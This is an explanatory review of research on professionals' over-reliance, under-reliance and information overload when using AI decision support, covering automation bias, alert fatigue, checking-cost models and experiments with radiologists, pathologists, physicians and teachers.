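# Over-reliance and information overload when professionals use AI for decision support

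## What over-reliance and information overload mean

Decision support is software that gives a person a recommendation, score, alert or summary but leaves the decision to them. Doctors, loan officers, recruiters, lawyers and military staff now use it, and much of it runs on AI. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist looks at a mammogram and assigns the findings a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which helps doctors decide the next step in care. An AI system displays its own category beside the image, and the radiologist can enter that category or a different one.

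Suppose AI software suggests too low a category for a mammogram, and the radiologist would have chosen a higher one on her own. If she enters the low one, the mistake is hers as well as the software's, and the patient may go home without a needed biopsy. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed radiologists wrong categories of this kind, and readers at every level of experience scored far worse on those images. A radiologist could also make the opposite mistake by overruling a correct category.

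### Four possible outcomes

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI-assisted decisions into four outcomes, based on whether the advice is right and whether the person accepts it.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

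Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring right advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so a person who accepts everything achieves it only while the system makes no mistakes. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also count handing over a decision that the AI should not make as over-reliance, which can be a fault even when the output is correct.

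Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten yes-or-no decisions and a system whose advice is right on seven of them. Someone who accepts all the advice gets seven decisions right, and someone who rejects it all gets three. Someone who accepts the advice on seven decisions could get anywhere from four to ten right, depending on which seven, so the rate of agreement alone is a poor measure of how well people decide.

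In experiments, people both accept wrong advice and reject right advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with AI advice that was right in 75% of cases. Participants accepted right advice in 54.2% of all decisions and wrong advice in 15.3%. They rejected right advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%. They were therefore correct in about 64% of decisions and would have done better by accepting all the advice. Their larger error was rejecting right advice, which a campaign against over-reliance alone would not have addressed. These were lay people judging cars for a fixed fee, and the proportions will not carry over to a hospital or a bank.

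Whether it is worse to accept an incorrect AI answer or reject a correct one depends on what else the person can rely on. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of community health workers, treats over-reliance as more serious because a worker who rejects a correct answer still has her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. That seems right where those alternatives are good, but it is much less convincing where the AI is more accurate than the person. A radiologist who overrules a correct cancer warning, for example, is relying on her own reading, which missed the cancer. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* collects cases from radiology, baggage screening and face matching in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone.

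One objection to grading reliance by outcome is that outcomes depend partly on luck. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the example of two loan applications with identical details, both of which an AI system rates as unlikely to default. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the table, a loan officer who accepted the advice both times relied appropriately once and over-relied once, though nothing distinguished the cases when she decided. The paper proposes asking instead whether, given what was known beforehand, one would have expected the AI to do better than the person. This is the fairer standard for judging a professional's conduct. Experimenters mostly use outcomes because they know the right answers and can count them. Luck also matters less when the evidence is visible on a scan than when predicting whether someone will repay a loan.

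Long written answers are hard to classify in the table. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may argue for both options or produce a five-paragraph memo with one wrong paragraph. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to count a user who agrees with the model's argument but doesn't follow its recommendation. They suggest, among other things, measuring how much of the model's text remains in the user's final draft and checking later whether the user reached the goal. Neither measure gives a simple count of right and wrong acceptances.

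### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It is only one possible cause of over-reliance, since a person may also accept wrong advice because she is in a hurry or lacks the knowledge to check it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result from the bias. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the radiologist enters the low category although the image points to a higher one. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when she passes over a lump because the software marked nothing. The table covers omission errors only if the absence of a prompt counts as advice.

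Automation complacency means that a person checks the underlying evidence less often, or stops checking it, after a long run of correct output. A complacent radiologist may never notice that the image conflicts with the software's category, whereas one with automation bias may notice and still side with the software. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because an observer sees the same wrong entry either way.

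Some early research on automation bias dealt with aviation. In simulator experiments described in In-Mind, faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions. In 1997, automation researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse", and treated them as opposite failures.

The corresponding tendency in under-reliance is algorithm aversion, in which people reject accurate advice because it came from a machine. Ibrahim and colleagues list distrust after past errors and people's overconfidence in their own ability among the causes of under-reliance. Five radiology societies warn their members of both tendencies in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

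### Trust, reliance and the judge-advisor design

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help one reach a goal when the result is uncertain, while reliance is a behaviour that an observer can record. Each can occur without the other. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a bank customer, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best course available, or may trust the adviser in general but decide that this particular advice is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues add that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also change what people do, whatever their level of trust.

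Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they doubted AI systems because of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They trusted human experts more but relied more on the AI, which the study attributes to social factors that made the AI easier to turn to. Similarly, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they trust a new tool therefore learns very little about how often they accept its mistakes.

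Behaviour alone does not show whether someone relied on advice either. A radiologist who enters the same category as the software may have followed it or reached the same view unaided. To tell which, a researcher needs to know what the radiologist would have decided without the advice. The judge-advisor design, which psychologists first used to study advice between people, provides this. The person (the judge) answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again, with the option to keep or change the first answer.

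For a yes-or-no question, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first answer matched the advice, because agreement from the start shows nothing about reliance. From the remaining four, they build two measures:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
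- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

A loan officer, for example, might first decide wrongly in 20 cases where the AI's advice is right. If she switches to the advice in 12 of them, her relative AI reliance is 60%, and the remaining 40% is under-reliance. In 10 other cases, her first decision is right and the advice is wrong. If she keeps her decision in 7 of them, her relative self-reliance is 70%, and the remaining 30% is over-reliance.

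The judge-advisor measure defines over-reliance more narrowly than the table does. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this narrower definition, in which over-reliance occurs only when wrong advice leads a person to change a right first answer to a wrong final one. Someone whose first answer was already wrong, and was then confirmed by equally wrong advice, counts as over-relying in the table but is excluded from the judge-advisor measure. Figures from the two methods are therefore not comparable. Both methods are common. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), ten graded only the final decision against the advice and ten used the narrower measures.

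Where the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their own estimate toward the advice, but it doesn't measure whether they should have moved. If a doctor puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and moves to 50%, she has moved 30 of the 40 percentage points between the two estimates, so her weight of advice is 0.75. A value of 0 would mean that she ignored the AI's estimate, and 1 would mean that she adopted it.

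Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice could make them look less reliant than they are at work, because they may cling to their first answer, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Many real systems also display the advice together with the case. For these reasons, Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to study advice that appears at once, though this doesn't show what the person would have done alone. Raees and Papangelis found the answer-first procedure in 20 of their 22 experiments. Twenty of the 22 also recruited novices, which is probably the greater obstacle to applying the results to professionals.

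### Information overload and alert fatigue

Information overload means receiving more information than one can process in the time available, so that decisions get worse or slower. Roetzel (2018), in *Information overload in the information age*, reviewed business research on the subject. Researchers have no single agreed definition, but they usually describe the relationship between information and decision quality as an upside-down U. Decisions improve as information increases from nothing, are best when the person reaches the limit of their capacity, and get worse beyond it. People reach that limit sooner with complex material, and Roetzel's definition also counts repetition and contradiction as part of the load.

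People's capacity to process information can be limited mentally, because short-term memory is small and they handle items one after another, or by a shortage of time or money. Roetzel gives the example of an auditor, who may read every voucher and lose track of the information, or may have too many vouchers to read. A clearer summary may help the auditor who has lost track, but the one with too many vouchers needs fewer of them or more colleagues.

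Alert fatigue is declining attention to alerts after many that were false or not useful. It can develop even when people have enough time to respond. For example, a nurse on a quiet ward may ignore the fortieth alarm because the first thirty-nine were of no use. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. If 100 alerts include 10 real emergencies, it is 10%. It depends partly on the threshold, the cut-off at which the system shows an output, interrupts the user or sends a case to a person. A hospital can estimate the positive predictive value in advance by running the system in shadow mode, which logs the output without showing it to staff. Once the alerts are live, the hospital can also record the override rate, the share of alerts that staff dismiss or do not follow, sometimes correctly.

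AI decision support can overload people in several ways. The most familiar is too many alerts, each of which interrupts other work. Another is too many options. A doctor given ten possible diagnoses has to weigh them all, including some she would never have considered and now has to rule out. Explanations can also be too long. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues showed one group only the AI's overall verdict. A second group also saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, each with its own explanation. The second group accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Its members made more correct decisions overall because the AI was usually right, but the extra material made them more compliant and no better at spotting errors.

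The last form of information overload comes from supervising several tools at once. Van Zyl describes psychologists who have to watch AI output, operate the interfaces and verify recommendations while listening to a client. He argues that each added interface uses more of their limited working memory. The argument is theoretical, and there is little direct evidence from psychologists so far.

Overload can lead to either of the errors in the table. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* reports a laboratory experiment that measured the mental workload of 34 people with electrodes on the scalp. Participants relied on the AI appropriately when a decision took little mental effort and tended to over-rely on it when a decision took a lot. The workload came from hard decisions rather than too much information, so the result is only indirect evidence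 about overload. Alert fatigue more often leads to under-reliance, because a doctor who dismisses forty alerts unread also dismisses the correct ones.

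## Why professionals accept wrong advice and why AI output overloads them

A professional who is neither lazy nor gullible can still accept wrong advice, because checking takes time away from other work and most checks find nothing. Several recent models start from this observation, and in some of them a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions.

### The cost of checking

In the simplest version, a person checks a piece of advice when

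p × d × L > c

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, and d is the chance that a check would catch the error. L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the cost of checking, in the same units as L. The left-hand side is the average loss that a check prevents.

Suppose a loan officer's checks catch half of the AI's errors (d = 0.5). A wrong decision costs 100 and a check costs 2, so checking is worthwhile when the AI's error rate, p, is above 4%. If she knows the AI errs in 4.5% of cases, a check saves 2.25 on average, so she checks every case and 2.25% of her decisions are wrong. The vendor then improves the system, and its error rate falls to 3.5%. A check now saves 1.75 on average, which is less than it costs, so she stops checking and 3.5% of her decisions are wrong.

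She has acted reasonably by her own accounts, since her average cost per decision fell from 4.25 before the upgrade (2 for the check and 2.25 in losses) to 3.5 afterwards. The problem arises when someone else bears most of the loss. If a wrong decision costs the bank 300 and she bears only 100 of that, the bank's average cost per decision rises from 8.75 to 10.5.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove a more general version. Their worker chooses whether to hand a task to the AI and how hard to check the result. Access to AI never leaves the worker worse off, because she can decline to use it, but it can leave her employer worse off. In their illustrative numbers, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks alone and the AI at 65%. If she hands over the work and catches half of the AI's errors, she succeeds at about 78%, but if she doesn't check it, she succeeds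 at only 65%. Two workers who differ only slightly in their skill at finding errors can end up with success rates that far apart. The workers in the model have no automation bias. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, find a related effect in another model, where more AI assistance can lower productivity if the AI is unreliable or workers' skill changes.

The loan officer example assumes that she checks each case fully or not at all. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) lets the checker choose how many minutes to spend. The first minutes find the most errors, and a better AI mainly shortens the check. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 to repair and 600 to put right if it slips through. A well-informed checker then lets errors through in about 0.85% of cases, whether the AI errs in 2% of cases or 30%. If the AI's error rate is below 0.85%,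 she doesn't check at all, and the errors that get through fall along with that rate. In this baseline, a better AI never leads to more errors getting through, but it leads to a few more in a variant where the checker stops at the first error she finds.

Lijo tested which assumption is closer to the truth, using AI reviewers. A Claude model checked short financial briefs against company filings, and its instructions set a penalty for each line it looked up and each error it missed. As in the loan officer's example, checking was mostly all or nothing. The model looked up either no lines or all nine in 96% of the 120 reviews. It switched from checking nothing to checking everything when the stated error rate rose from 2% to 5%, close to the 4.5% at which a full check became worthwhile. But the model was doing the arithmetic in its instructions, so the result is little evidence of how a tired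 human would behave. There were also too few faulty briefs at low error rates to show whether a better AI led to more errors.

Experiments with people support parts of the formula. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. When the maze was easy, the AI's explanations did not change over-reliance. When it was hard, an explanation made checking the AI's answer much less work than solving the maze, and over-reliance fell. It also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when a correct answer paid more. These results match the formula's predictions for c and L, although a bonus for solving a maze is a very different stake from a patient's diagnosis.

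*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found more mixed results among 2,784 online workers who judged whether an AI had copied emissions figures correctly from company reports. Workers who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, and were no less accurate. Effort clearly mattered, though here it was the effort of correcting an error after finding it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no effect. Neither did making the first three figures all right or all wrong, which should have changed people's estimate of p. The bonus was only 75 pence, so I would not read much into that result alone, but the formula predicts the effect of effort better than the effects of reward or experience.

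In the same experiment, d varied with the type of error. Workers caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and 77% of those copied from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counts as an emission. Checking is least reliable, and takes the most work, when it requires judgement. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms this difficulty limits the use of AI more than the error rate does. A tool that copies fields from a form pays for itself even if staff review everything, but one that offers judgements may not, because checking a judgement takes nearly as much work as making it.

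### How a run of correct advice lowers the guard

The p in the formula is a belief, which can change over time. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models perceived reliability as a weighted average of what people hear about a system and what they see of it. Suppose the loan officer hears that the AI errs in 5% of cases and gives that figure as much weight as 20 cases of her own. If the next six results she checks are correct, she puts the error rate at 3.8%, below the 4% at which checking is worthwhile, and stops checking. A system that errs in 5% of cases will produce six correct results in a row about three times in four. She then no longer finds the errors that would make her start checking again, and the defaults may take years to appear.

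Trattner has only simulated the model, but cites experiments that support its main assumption, which is that people monitor an aid less once it has proved reliable, and that those who have seen it fail check more than those who have only heard that it can. Lijo's AI reviewer also checked less when its instructions understated the error rate. When they put the rate at 3% and the true rate was 30%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine lines than when they gave the true rate, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of briefs. With the true rate in its instructions, it missed no wrong figures.

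Too much doubt is also harmful, because it wastes time on needless checks. In Lijo's model, underestimating the AI's error rate by a factor of ten causes almost five times as much loss as overestimating it by a factor of ten. This loss includes only the time spent checking and the errors missed, not the correct advice that people reject because they distrust the AI.

An employer could try to keep people checking by making errors cost them more. The loan officer would keep checking an AI that errs in 1% of cases only if an error cost her personally more than 400, and at 0.1% the figure rises to 4,000. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says a firm may reasonably delay a better AI, run it without oversight, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps staff alert. Bastani and Cachon see more promise in AI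 with predictable weaknesses, because people can then focus their checks on the cases where it is more likely to err.

### Blame for overruling the AI

The paradox can also arise when checking takes no effort. In *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024), the person starts with both her own reading of the case and the AI's, but concern about how others will judge her decision distorts it.

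In a hypothetical case, a doctor is right 80% of the time on her own, and 60% of her patients are healthy. A correct decision is worth 1 to her. If she and the AI are both wrong, she loses 1, because she shares the blame with the AI. If she overrules the AI and the AI was right, she loses 3. These payoffs are one way to fill in the model's numerical example.

While the AI is less than 75% accurate, her best policy is to use both readings. She follows her own unless she sees disease and the AI does not, in which case she goes with the AI because most patients are healthy. She is right about 81% of the time. Once the AI's accuracy passes 75%, her best policy is to always follow it, and her own accuracy falls to 75%.

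The change comes from cases where the AI warns of disease and she sees none. At the threshold, the patient is still twice as likely to be healthy as ill, so overruling the warning would be right two times in three. But she loses 3 when overruling is wrong. On average, overruling and following leave her equally badly off, and even a slight further gain in the AI's accuracy makes following the better choice.

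The model also produces under-reliance. Suppose the professional gains 3 for being right when the AI is wrong, and faces no extra penalty for being wrong alone. Once her own accuracy rises slightly above 75%, she ignores an AI that is 80% accurate, and correct decisions again fall from 81% to 75%. Both drops disappear when the extra reward for being right alone equals the extra penalty for being wrong alone.

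All of this is theory. For the payoffs, Lagziel and Tsodikovich point to research on tennis umpires, which estimated that umpires have a strong aversion to being overruled by AI. This is some evidence that people mind being corrected by a machine, but an umpire whose call is reversed in front of a crowd is in a different position from a doctor reading advice in private. The size of the drop also depends on how heavily hospitals or banks punish a lone mistake, which is a separate question.

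### Anchoring, divided attention and fluent text

People can anchor on the AI's answer as well as on their own first one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In their final answers, the experts gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's estimate and 0.55 to their own earlier one. The weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 without a time limit to 0.48 with ten seconds per image.

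Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible, so a weight near one half is not a bias in itself. The experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it, although practice may explain part of the gain because everyone worked alone first. The harm was at the 25% cut-off that matters for DNA sequencing, where the AI's advice moved 38 of 560 estimates from the right side to the wrong one and 29 from wrong to right.

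If anchoring were strong, seeing the AI's answer first should do more harm than seeing it second. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, a difference that could be chance. But the AI alone scored 87%, so being drawn towards its answers did them little harm. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found the effect in its title among trainee teachers, but did not measure what caused it. Order probably matters most when the advice is wrong.

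A second task raises c in the formula, because another patient has to wait while a clinician rechecks a scan. Rosbach and colleagues note that researchers have linked automation bias mainly to multitasking, but have also found it in people with only one task, perhaps because the advice was hard to verify. Findings on time pressure conflict, with some experiments showing more reliance on automation under a deadline and others less.

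Fluent writing can make wrong advice seem correct. In a colleague's report, clumsy writing and missing references often go with careless thinking, so readers use them as a quick test of quality. But a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced software developers took similar shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct because it had passed its automated tests. These shortcuts are well documented. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues from organisation theory that AI proposals come with a plausible justification, so a manager short of time can adopt the reasoning along with the recommendation.

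### Counting the same evidence twice

A person may weigh the AI's advice carefully and honestly and still make the wrong decision, because both have looked at the same evidence.

Suppose that 20% of a doctor's patients have a disease, and that a certain shadow on a scan is four times as common in patients who have it. The odds of disease start at 1 to 4. When she sees the shadow, they rise to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. The AI then flags the same scan because of the same shadow. The flag adds no new evidence, so the probability is still 50%. If she treats it as separate, equally strong evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 80%. If her threshold for operating is 70%, she would now operate. If the AI had instead relied on an equally informative blood test that she had not seen, 80% would have been correct.

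Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when the harm from double counting evidence outweighs the value of the AI's advice. More evidence never hurts, on average, someone who combines it correctly, but it can hurt someone who double counts. When the AI's evidence overlaps little with the person's, its advice still helps her. With moderate overlap, a strong AI helps, but a weak one makes her decisions worse than if she had worked alone. With heavy overlap, assistance is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the AI should decide alone.

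There is evidence that professionals double count information. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of several hundred radiologists by Alex Moehring and collaborators. Radiologists given an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of the radiologists. They failed to account for the evidence they shared with the AI, and they also gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, so the same people both over-relied and under-relied on it. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the radiologist does not already have, could sometimes make a better team.

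### Why more information can make decisions worse

Roetzel's upside-down U rises because the first few facts about a case usually resolve the most uncertainty. The fall is harder to explain, because a person could in principle ignore any information she doesn't need.

Suppose a doctor has ten minutes for a patient, each item on the screen takes a minute to read, and four items matter. If the system displays ten items, including those four, she reads them all. If it displays twenty in no useful order, she reads only ten and on average misses two of the four, even if she is not tired or confused. She would read all four if the system put them first, so the downward side of the curve assumes that people cannot quickly tell what to skip. The curve is a generalisation from business research, and it does not show how many alerts or pages are too many for a given job.

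Counting the items a professional receives leaves out the time lost to interruptions. If a nurse receives 40 alerts in a shift and dismisses each one in ten seconds, she spends less than seven minutes on them. If she also needs a minute each time to find her place in the task she left, the total is about 47 minutes, whether the alerts are right or wrong. The one-minute figure is an assumption, and the true figure will depend on the work.

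People adapt to this by no longer reading. Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026), in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describe alert fatigue as a gradual shift from deliberate to habitual dismissal. At first a doctor reads a drug warning, considers the patient and rejects the warning. Later she recognises the box and closes it. Her early dismissals may have been correct, but once they become habitual she also closes warnings she would have acted on if she had read them.

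The evidence for this shift is mostly observational. Alruwaili and colleagues cite British research in which overrides became more common as alerts increased. Habit could explain this, but so could doctors reading every alert and correctly rejecting the many poor ones. A study across 14 hospitals is more telling because it linked override rates to where the alert appeared on the screen. An alert's position has no bearing on the patient's risk, so it should not influence a doctor who weighs each warning on its merits.

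### How overload and over-reliance feed each other

Professionals who lack the time to judge each case need a rule that covers them all, and the simplest rules are to accept everything or to dismiss everything. Their choice probably depends on how reliable they expect the output to be. Accepting all of an AI's rankings looks reasonable to a recruiter who believes that 95% are sound, as does silencing every alarm to a nurse who believes that 90% are false. Ease also matters, since accepting a recommendation that the software has already filled in takes no effort, and dismissing a pop-up takes one click.

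Either habit tends to persist because it keeps people from seeing their mistakes. The recruiter who accepts every ranking does not discover the good candidates it left out, and the nurse who silences every alarm rarely learns which ones were real. Their beliefs about the system stop changing, even if the system gets better or worse.

Experiments have tested parts of this account. In the pathology study, participants gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. The AI's advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 7% of all estimates, with or without a time limit, but those wrong answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. The brain-recording experiment described earlier also found more over-reliance on decisions that took more mental effort. However, neither study varied the number of alerts or documents, and the conflicting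 results on time pressure leave it unclear when people under strain will rely on the AI and when they will ignore it. The claim that overload pushes people to one extreme or the other is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that still needs a direct test.

Attempts to fix one problem can also worsen the other. Explanations, confidence scores and confirmation boxes added to reduce over-reliance all take time to read, and in the used-car experiment, extra explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. If an organisation cuts the number of alerts to reduce overload, staff may take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well and make omission errors.

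## Experiments that put errors into the advice

When a doctor follows wrong AI advice at work, it is hard to tell whether the advice caused her mistake, because she might have made it anyway. To find out whether wrong advice causes mistakes, experimenters choose cases with known answers, attach wrong advice to some of them, and usually choose at random who sees it. If the people who see wrong advice do worse than similar people who don't, the advice probably caused the difference.

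Wrong advice looks more harmful when the comparison is with right advice than when it is with no advice. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 60% of cases correctly alone, 85% with right advice and 50% with wrong advice. Her accuracy with wrong advice is 35 percentage points lower than with right advice, but only 10 points lower than when she works alone. The other 25 points are the improvement she would have got from right advice. Some of the best-known experiments have no unaided condition, so they measure only the difference between right and wrong advice.

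### Trained doctors and a flawed chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual references. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

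Three other physicians, who did not know which group each participant was in, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Participants with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

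Each average covers all six cases, including the three for which both groups had sound advice. If the errors did not affect scores on those three, the drop on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Some physicians may have avoided the errors by not consulting ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted it.

Everyone in the trial had the training, so the result shows that it was not enough but not how much it helped. (Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard on 72 physicians with AI training.) The trial also had no group that worked without AI. In a companion trial by the same team, led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of LUMS in Pakistan, 58 physicians scored 71% on average with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. The two trials'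 scores are not directly comparable, but the gap in the companion trial is wide enough that doctors whose AI advice was wrong half the time may still have done better than they would have without it.

### Pathologists and radiologists with a real system's errors

Errors that researchers invent may not resemble the mistakes real systems make, so Rosbach and colleagues used a working model in the pathology experiment described earlier. The model was very accurate on about half of the images and had substantial error rates on the rest. Its wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in earlier medical studies.

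That 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was already wrong without it. The share must have been higher among estimates where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues also describe the experts as reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were correct.

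A pilot study in *Radiology* in July 2026 also used real AI errors. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham asked ten readers to interpret 60 mammograms without AI, as a baseline, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. The test set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked.

According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% on cancers the tool missed (omission errors). False alarms did not cause a similar drop. On normal mammograms that the tool had marked, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

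The team took this to mean that readers can dismiss a false alarm but are badly affected when the tool misses a cancer, and it advised vendors to concentrate on reducing misses. Alternatively, the tool may have made readers less willing to recall women for further tests in general, which would lead them to miss more cancers and also clear more healthy women. Eye-tracking gives some support to the team's view, since readers looked less intently at the missed cancers when they had the AI, but the differences were slight (0.44 against 0.47 fixations per second). Median reading time also rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more.

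### Doctors who could see the results

In most of these experiments, participants never learn whether they were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) told physicians after every decision whether they were right, to see if they would correct a faulty AI on their own.

In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was unrelated to recovery, as 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still gave the drug more often to patients labeled "highly sensitive" and generally continued to trust the classification.

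Suppose, for example, that a physician gives the drug to 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and to 15 of the other 30. On average, 18 patients in the first group and 13 or 14 in the second will recover. The label appears to be right, but only because she treated more of the patients who had it. To find the error, she would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

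Even that comparison would be weak evidence. With 24 treated patients in one group and 15 in the other, the recovery rates would differ by 15 percentage points or more about one time in three by chance alone. A physician with no reason to doubt the AI could therefore reasonably keep some trust in its labels after 60 patients. The physicians' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because the drug did nothing for anyone and they did not realise it.

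The physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Those who rated it higher did not follow its labels significantly more when giving the drug, so this is another case in which trust did not predict reliance. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same failure to learn among anonymous internet users, using patient labels they did not attribute to an AI. Physicians may therefore have trouble doubting any official-looking classification, not only an AI's.

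### The same error from a colleague and from an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) isolated the effect of the AI label by showing 1,339 Greek teachers the same grading mistakes and changing only who had supposedly made them. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an AI grader. For some teachers the work deserved an 8, so the grade was too harsh, and for others it deserved a 2, so the grade was too lenient. Each teacher also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were correct, then entered her own grade.

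When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. With the human label, their own grades were about 1.4 points from the fair grade, and the AI label widened that gap by 0.3 points, or 22%, after adjustment. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, and the average gap was between 1.8 and 1.9 points with either label. Teachers left much of the error in place even when they thought a person had made it.

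The extra deference to a harsh AI was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, although the differences between subgroups are uncertain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how competent teachers thought the AI was. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The researchers also asked about competence only after the teachers had graded the work, so the answers may partly reflect the grades.

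### Earlier experiments

The mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues is probably the best-known experiment of this kind. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested categories from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy was between 37 and 60 percentage points lower on the mammograms with wrong suggestions, depending on the radiologists' experience. Some of this gap exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, and the study did not measure how well they read without suggestions. However, the least experienced group correctly rated only about one in five of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, and they would probably have done better alone.

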